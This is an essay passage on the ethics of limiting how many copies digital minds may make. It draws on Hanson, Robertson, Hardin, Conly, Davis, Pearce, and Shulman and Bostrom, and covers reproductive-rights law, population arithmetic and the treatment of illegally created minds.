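### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks too little selection is the greater danger. In his view, the world's dominant culture now has few rivals and faces weak selection, so harmful customs can spread uncorrected. His main evidence is falling fertility. He expects the world's population to start shrinking within a few decades, which would bring a long pause in innovation. Unless something changes, he expects small, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, whose numbers have long doubled every two decades, to replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. A competitive economy of digital minds would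 restore strong selection. Hanson therefore thinks limiting their reproduction would commit society to continued cultural drift, however harmful it proves.

Variety matters to this argument because selection needs many competitors to pick out the better ones reliably, as the Moran formula shows. Suppose there are only ten cultures, and one has a 10% advantage over the rest. It has a 15% chance of taking over, hardly better than the 10% it would have without the advantage. A culture that is 10% worse than the others still has a 6% chance. With 10,000 cultures, the better one has a 9% chance, about 900 times what it would have without the advantage, and the worse one has practically no chance.

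A ceiling on numbers leaves selection in place, so Hanson's objection applies less to the ceiling than to Bostrom's taxes and to enforcers with permanently fixed values. An authority could let thousands of self-governing societies compete for places under one ceiling. But the cultures that spread would then be those best at winning places, and their members might be the drudges that Bostrom fears.

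Hanson also needs to show that an adaptive culture is a good one. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make its victory good. Falling fertility is also weaker evidence of decline in a society that has chosen to limit its numbers, since it needs only enough new minds to fill vacant places.

Hanson could answer that low fertility is only the easiest symptom to measure. A culture without competitors might also gradually stop maintaining its computers, doing research or telling the truth, and nothing outside would force it to change. The authority could compare the societies it governed to detect such decline, and copy what worked in the healthiest. It would need a standard of health that did not drift, but if it made that standard permanent, it could not correct any mistakes in it.

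## Reproductive freedom and the rights of minds that can copy themselves

Even if a limit on copying caught every evader and kept selection in check, it could still wrong the minds it governed by stopping them from making others when they wanted to. For humans, international declarations treat that choice as a right. In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart. In 1974 the World Population Conference in Bucharest extended this right to all couples and individuals. The Cairo population conference of 1994 restated it and said people should be free to make such decisions without discrimination, coercion or violence. The conference also asked them to consider their responsibilities to their children and their community, but left this to their consciences, since a state that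 enforced it would be using the coercion that the same passage rules out.

### What procreative liberty protects

The best-known theory of this right is in the legal scholar John Robertson's book *Children of Choice* (1994). As Kirkus Reviews summarises it, procreative liberty is the freedom to decide whether to have children. Everyone has it, fertile or infertile, and the state may interfere only if it can show a compelling interest. *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom* (Robertson 2008) calls most liberties "presumptive rights", meaning that a strong enough competing interest can justify infringing them. A limit on copying might therefore be justified even if the right covers copying, though the state would need much less of a reason if it doesn't.

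Whether reproductive freedom covers a mind copying itself depends on why that freedom matters. Suter (2008) distinguishes theories that base reproductive rights on personal autonomy, bodily integrity, family privacy and equality. All these grounds apply to a pregnancy, but when a mind copies itself, some can apply without the others.

Much of the horror at what states have done to prevent births comes from the violation of bodily integrity. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the forced sterilisation of people whom officials considered mentally defective, and it has never overruled the decision. Robertson objects to limits on how many eggs a fertility clinic may fertilise, such as the limit of three embryos that Italy set in 2004, partly because they could make women go through extra rounds of hormones and surgery. Refusing to start a program on a computer doesn't interfere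 with anyone's body. A similar objection would apply only if the authority edited minds to stop them from copying themselves, which would interfere with a mind about as directly as surgery does with a body.

The family-based argument for reproductive freedom covers some kinds of digital reproduction better than others. A critical review of the book in Humanum Review quotes Robertson as limiting the liberty to actions that "aim to produce healthy, normal children for rearing". A copy of a lawyer is already an adult with a profession and needs no rearing, so the argument covers copying her less well.

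Robertson (2000), in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited*, applied his theory to children grown from an embryo with a living person's DNA. He would protect cloning by couples who have no other way to have a healthy child related to them. But he says that an infertile couple wants a child with a genetic connection to them, not a copy of one partner. This weakens the argument that emulations, which have neither eggs nor sperm, are all infertile and need copying as a remedy. Emulations with the same wish as the couple could make a digital child, a new mind that combined traits of both parents and still had to grow up. The wish for a family justifies making such a child much better than it justifies copying oneself.

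Sparrow raises a related doubt about human cloning in *Therapeutic Cloning and Reproductive Liberty*. If cloning embryos for medical use is legitimate, the genetic tie between a clone and the donor seems to carry less moral weight than the tie between parent and child in ordinary reproduction.

Of the grounds for reproductive freedom, self-determination applies best to copying oneself. Robertson argues that control over reproduction matters because it is central to a person's identity and to the meaning of her life, and an emulation might feel the same about making a copy of herself to finish her novel. But even for humans, Robertson leaves open whether fertile people have a right to clone themselves. They would be claiming a right to select a child's entire genome as well as a right to reproduce, and he mentions possible limits on the number of clones. Somebody who makes an exact copy of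 herself also selects all its memories, skills and attachments. A mind that only wants insurance against death needs just a backup, which a well-drafted rule would allow without a licence.

The copy has its own claim to self-determination. Havstad argues that people who defend cloning in the name of personal liberty must also consider, and try to prevent, psychological harm to the clone. Robertson thinks critics exaggerate this harm, because a clone would grow in a different womb and have a different upbringing from the donor. Neither difference protects a copied emulation, which may wake up remembering a marriage and a house that the original will keep. Dillard (2010), in *Future Children as Property*, objects more generally to treating the decision to have a child as a matter of personal liberty or family privacy, and copying also creates another person who has to live with the decision.

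A right to equal treatment can protect people even where they have no right to reproduce in a particular way. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the state sterilise repeat offenders for stealing chickens but not for embezzlement. A copying rule that exempted one firm or one type of mind without good reason could be challenged on the same ground.

These grounds give little support to copying in large numbers. An essay in *Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century* points out that the interest in becoming a parent has many components, whose weight varies with circumstances. A few children satisfy most of them, and the thousandth copy adds very little. Robertson leaves open whether the freedom covers even having two children at once, as when fertility patients want twins and others would bear the extra medical costs.

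### The case for limiting human births

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the classic case for coercive limits on births in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herders who share a pasture each gain the full value of an extra animal but bear only part of the harm from overgrazing, so they add animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state were in a similar position. If children starved whenever their parents could not support them, the public would have no interest in controlling births, but a welfare state pays to keep them alive. He therefore rejected the United Nations' view that families should decide their own size, and called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He argued that appeals to conscience would be self-defeating, because people who ignored them would have more children and pass on that tendency.

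Human birth rates have fallen further without coercion than Hardin expected. Since he wrote, the world's average fertility has dropped from about five children per woman to a little over two, and it fell in many countries that never set a legal limit. His argument fits digital minds better, because a few that chose to copy themselves could undo the restraint of all the others within months.

The philosopher Sarah Conly makes a more moderate case in *One Child* (2016). She accepts that people have a strong interest in being parents, but thinks one child satisfies it. She argues that nobody has a right to a second child when the extra people would seriously harm others. She would enforce the limit with penalties such as fines, but rejects forced abortion and sterilisation.

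Critics answer with the history of such policies. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, during a state of emergency, many under heavy pressure. Chinese officials used similar methods. Robertson notes that both conservatives and liberals in America condemn forced contraception and abortion, even in overpopulated societies. US law treats forced abortion and sterilisation as political persecution, so victims can qualify as refugees.

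Much of this history concerns what officials did to people's bodies, which a rule about computers would not repeat. But critics also object that the burden fell on people with little say in the policy, such as prisoners and the poor. That objection could apply to digital minds, which may have no vote in the society that limits them. Hardin wanted a majority of the people affected to agree to the coercion. A limit that applies only to digital minds would not meet that condition if only humans voted on it.

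### Long life in exchange for few children

The philosopher John K. Davis proposes a policy called Forced Choice in his book *New Methuselahs* (2018), and more briefly in ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*. Under this policy, people may use medicine that greatly extends their lives only if they accept a limit on how many children they have. Those who keep a normal lifespan may have as many as they like.

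With the demographer Shahin Davoudpour, Davis calculated what would happen if a billion people lived to 150 on average. At 1.5 children per woman, the population triples in 125 years. At 0.5 children, it grows by only a third. A simple sum gives nearly the same results. If each couple has c children, each generation is c/2 times as large as the one before, so as long as nobody dies, N people can grow to at most

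N(1 + c/2 + (c/2)² + …) = N/(1 − c/2).

| Children per couple | Equivalent number of copies per mind | Most that 1 billion can become if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 billion |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 billion |
| 2 | 1 | no maximum |

If people live to 150 and generations are about 30 years apart, five generations are alive at once. At 1.5 children per woman, a billion people grow to 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32, or about 3 billion, which matches Davis's figure. On these assumptions, the population should shrink once the oldest generation dies, because each new generation is a quarter smaller than the last, although Davis says it would stay at 3 billion indefinitely. When fertility is this low, longer lives cause a large rise in population, but the rise lasts only if people stop dying.

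Digital minds with backups might hardly ever die, so the table describes them better than it describes humans. A copy has one parent instead of two, so a limit of one copy per mind is equivalent to two children per couple, and the population could grow forever under it. Conly's limit of one child per couple would correspond to one copy for every two minds, which would still double the population before growth stopped.

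Davis defends Forced Choice with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which a government may restrict people's liberty to prevent them from harming others. An overcrowded world would harm people who could not afford a longer life or did not want one. With digital minds, much of the harm would come from falling wages, and it is less obvious that the principle covers this. Mill thought it did, writing in *On Liberty* (1859) that having more than a very few children in an overpopulated country is a serious offence against everyone who lives by their labour, because the children's competition lowers wages. He also accepted laws that forbade couples to marry until they could show the means to support a family, a precursor of the birth bond. However, in the same book he denies that people who lose a job to a competitor have any right to protection from the loss. Mill's view of births therefore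 supports a limit based on wages, but he does not fully explain why workers should be protected from one kind of competition and not the other.

Davis also argues that people who choose a longer life under this policy have in effect consented to the limit. They might object that they never agreed to face the choice. He suggests that the right to life covers only the medical help people need for a normal lifespan, so the state is withholding nothing they were entitled to.

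People could be offered the same bargain for emulation, accepting a limit on copying in exchange for a life that need not end. A person who signed before her scan would have consented, and all her copies would remember signing. The argument does not apply to minds built from scratch, because nobody gave them a choice and they have no normal lifespan as an alternative.

States might also fail to enforce such a policy. Davis (2023), in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, rejects the objection that radical life extension is probably wrong if society will probably fail to limit births. A similar objection to digital minds would be that nobody should build minds that can copy themselves until someone can enforce a limit on copying. Such a delay is easier to accept than a ban on life extension, because it usually would not leave anyone to die of old age. The exception is a dying person who hopes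 to survive as an emulation.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks strict limits on reproduction may be unavoidable once people stop ageing. In BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), he predicts that births will become rare and tightly controlled, whether the Earth can hold 15 billion people or 150 billion. He imagines compulsory long-acting contraception from an early age, and calls the potential loss of bodily autonomy and procreative liberty "especially troubling". The only alternative he sees is state rationing of anti-ageing treatment, which he finds hardly credible. He does not apply this argument to digital minds. He assumes that people will keep their biological bodies, and sees no evidence that an upload would be conscious.

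### The parity argument

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on digital minds by imagining humans with the same powers. Their example of parents who can make a baby every few minutes from garden debris supports an argument with three premises:

1. If humans could reproduce every few minutes, it would be acceptable to limit how often they did so.
2. Some digital minds can reproduce at least that quickly, with similar consequences for everyone else.
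3. A limit that would be acceptable for humans is also acceptable for digital minds in the same position.
4. It is therefore acceptable to limit how often those digital minds reproduce.

Shulman and Bostrom support the premise about humans mainly by predicting that societies would adopt such limits. That prediction does not show that the limits would be justified, since American states once adopted sterilisation laws. A better reason to accept the premise is that the babies in the example come out of a reactor, so inspectors could enforce the limit without touching anybody's body. The example therefore does not involve bodily integrity, which is one of the strongest grounds for procreative liberty. Digital minds also lack this ground, so the example fits them well, but it does not support limits on pregnancy.

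In their propositions on digital minds, prepared for publication in a Cambridge journal in 2025, Bostrom and Shulman list freedom of reproduction, along with freedom of speech and of thought, among the rights that society would have to adapt for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which let billionaires speak but restrict how much they can spend on political speech, so that they can't drown out everyone else.

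The argument for restricting copying depends on how fast digital minds can copy themselves, so it should treat a slow digital mind the same way as a human. Suppose a digital mind runs on hardware that takes 20 years to grow, so it can make only one copy in that time. By parity, it should be as free to reproduce as a human couple, and a law requiring every digital mind to get a licence would treat it unfairly.

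Suppose a rich man uses artificial wombs to have 10,000 children a year. He is human, but he can reproduce in large numbers like the people in the thought experiment, so a consistent authority would demand a bond from him too.

A rule that binds only machines is therefore fair only while being a machine is a reliable sign of fast reproduction. Laws often rely on rough signs like this, as when a minimum driving age excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds. But the authority could regulate the speed of reproduction directly, perhaps by letting anyone, human or digital, have five new minds every 20 years and requiring a bond for any more. Each new mind would have to wait 20 years for its own allowance, as human children roughly do already. Without the wait, every copy could use its allowance on its first day, and five rounds of copying would turn one mind into 3,906.

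Even with the wait, a lineage that used its whole allowance would grow sixfold every 20 years. An allowance low enough to prevent this would also restrict large human families. A society would therefore have to limit those families, accept fast digital growth, or justify treating humans and digital minds differently.

If the aim is to save resources, applying the same rules to human and digital reproduction may even favour digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A baby would then use as much energy as 120 digital minds, so an authority that wanted to save energy should restrict human births first. One argument for exempting humans is that people are entitled to favour members of their own community, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners.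 Shulman and Bostrom reply that a person's digital advisers and colleagues may be more a part of their community than human strangers on the other side of the world.

### Equal status without equal rules

The step from humans to digital minds relies on a principle that Shulman and Bostrom call substrate non-discrimination, which holds that a digital mind matters as much as a human one if the two have the same functionality and conscious experience, whatever each is made of. "Functionality" is better read as how a mind works, so that an emulation matters as much as the person whose brain it came from. If it also included the ability to copy oneself in seconds, the principle would not apply to a human and an emulation.

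Equal status does not always require equal treatment. In an example from Bostrom and Shulman, doctors may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more, without thinking the older one matters less. By the same reasoning, a stricter limit on minds that copy themselves quickly is compatible with equal status if the reason for the limit would also apply to a human who reproduced as fast.

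*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for the research group Arb, objects that the principle still permits discrimination by substrate. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the principle and still hold that digital minds have no interests. Pearce takes nearly this view of uploads. Under this view, a ban on copying an upload need not raise more questions about the upload's rights than a ban on copying a film would about the film's. The parity argument will not persuade people who hold this view to respect digital minds, but they would accept a limit on copying more readily.

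The same post questions whether fairness requires equal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people more because their needs are greater, and few people consider this unfair. A society could likewise pay humans a larger basic income than digital minds, but this would only delay the point at which copying exhausts the budget. If each digital mind received a thousandth of a human's payment, the budget could support a thousand times as many of them, but a population that doubled every week would reach that number only ten weeks later.

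### What to do with a mind made illegally

A mind created illegally has interests once it is running, unlike a copy that was never made because the applicant was refused a licence. Shulman and Bostrom hold that a mind's origin makes no difference to its moral status, so on their view the illegally created mind matters morally as much as a licensed one.

Deleting the excess copies would bring the population back to the legal number at once. A defender might say that nobody is lost because the original survives, but Kamm rejects this reasoning for clones in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*. Even if someone shared her genes and every observable trait, she argues, she would not be replaceable to herself, and the duplicate would not significantly compensate her for losing her life.

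The case for deleting a copy is strongest in the first few minutes after it is made. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether the original and the copy are two instances of one person. If so, deleting one after a minute erases only a minute of that person's memories, while deleting it after a year destroys friendships and experiences that exist nowhere else. Inspectors will usually find a copy long after its first minute, so treating the two as one person would seldom help the authority justify deletion.

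Pausing an illegal mind would keep its file and free the hardware. The mind would lose no subjective time, although its friends might have moved on by the time it resumed. But the pause might never end. In an earlier example, inspectors stopped 24,000 illegal minds a year. Under the replacement rule, a population of 10 billion with a one-in-a-million annual risk of death has only 10,000 places a year for new minds. Even if illegal minds got every place, leaving none for honest applicants, the queue of paused minds would grow by 14,000 a year.

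Letting all 24,000 minds run would raise a population of 10 billion by only 0.00024% a year. An authority that keeps cheating rare can therefore spare the minds it finds without adding much to the population. The harder problem is that sparing them could encourage more cheating, because anyone whose only aim was to create more minds would have succeeded.

Giving illegal copies a smaller vote would remove one motive for making them, but it would penalise the copy for what its maker did. Courts have rejected similar burdens on children. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled against a Louisiana law that put a dead worker's children at a disadvantage in claiming compensation because their parents were unmarried. It reasoned that no child is responsible for its own birth.

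This defence is harder to apply when a mind copies itself, because the copy remembers deciding to break the law. Bostrom and Shulman compare related instances to earlier and later stages of one person's life, and suggest that they may share responsibilities. On that view, the copy is as much an offender as the original, and a court could divide the penalty between them. A copy that a firm started from a stolen file has no memory of such a decision and is only a victim.

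Penalties on the maker alone raise the fewest moral objections. They should work best against firms that copy for profit, especially if the court gives the copy's earnings to the copy. They work less well against somebody who wants more minds like herself to exist, because the copy still exists after she is fined. The authority could withdraw two future places from her lineage for each illegal copy, but this would also penalise relatives who had done nothing wrong.

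### Designing minds not to want copies

If designers made digital minds that had no wish to copy themselves, a limit on copying would frustrate far fewer of them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving an AI particular motivations is not wrong in general, although some ways of doing so may be.

Their earlier paper compares such design with genetically engineering human children to have chosen dispositions. Many people would object that this engineering shapes a person's desires while bypassing the person's own mind and will. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but a programmer may have no such default and has to choose some set of preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the chosen ones, whereas designers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts.

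Both differences apply to minds built from scratch, but not to emulations. An emulation inherits the wishes of the person who was scanned, perhaps including a strong wish for descendants. Pearce expects that biological intervention could change the human urge to have children, and thinks this would probably be easier than defeating ageing. Removing the urge is much like any other treatment if the person freely chooses it, but if the state requires it, it resembles sterilisation and is in one respect worse, because it removes the desire that would have led her to object.

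Shulman and Bostrom's warning about engineered consent is mainly about minds that would agree to misery or exploitation. A mind designed with no interest in copying itself gives up much less, if the rest of its life is good. The design is more suspect when the designer profits from it. For example, a company could build minds that never wanted to copy themselves but always agreed when the company wanted to copy them. These minds would not copy themselves illegally, but the company could still start a million of them, so the design would not reduce the pressure from owners to make more copies.

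Exceptions would also spread. Pearce points out that if most people responsibly give up having children, any inherited tendency to cheat could be highly adaptive, at least in the short run.

Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. A population that saw no value in new minds might never raise a limit on their number, even if it was far too low. Designers could reduce this risk by making minds indifferent to copying themselves but still able to care whether other minds should exist.

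### Oppression and the loss of good lives

Hanson thinks proposals to keep digital minds servile to humans and stop their cultures from moving away from ours look a lot like slavery. He points out that humans do little to control their own descendants' culture beyond teaching them when they are young.

A limit on copying is not slavery in itself, since a parent under a two-child law can still own property, change jobs and leave the country. But the authority enforcing the limit might inspect every computer, decide which minds may exist and approve their goals. Those powers would make it much easier to enslave digital minds, even if that was not their original purpose. Giving digital minds a vote on the limit, and applying the limit to humans who reproduce as fast, would answer part of Hanson's charge, but would not satisfy anyone who thinks the freedom to create descendants matters more than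 what the limit protects.

Other critics would object that a limit prevents good lives. Shulman and Bostrom note that many moral views treat creating happy people as an important good. On those views, a future without digital minds who could have flourished would be a catastrophe. Other people agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If he is right, failing to create a happy mind is not in itself wrong.

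Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict view of this kind would give people no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* answers that one can reject the strict view and still hold that creating happy people is neutral. Someone could care a great deal about the people who will live after climate change without thinking there should be more of them.

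The two sides might be able to compromise, because a limit need not mean a small population. Shulman and Bostrom describe a division in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing very efficiently. Somebody who cares only about total wellbeing should find this about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because a digital economy would be very rich.

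According to the post for Arb, the 90% figure lacks a clear argument. The figure seems to be based on the assumption that extra wealth soon stops making much difference to a human life, but Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that future humans might find new and expensive ways to live much better.

Even if the figure is right, the division protects only the human share. Unless the digital minds also limited their numbers, they could keep copying themselves until each had barely enough to keep running.
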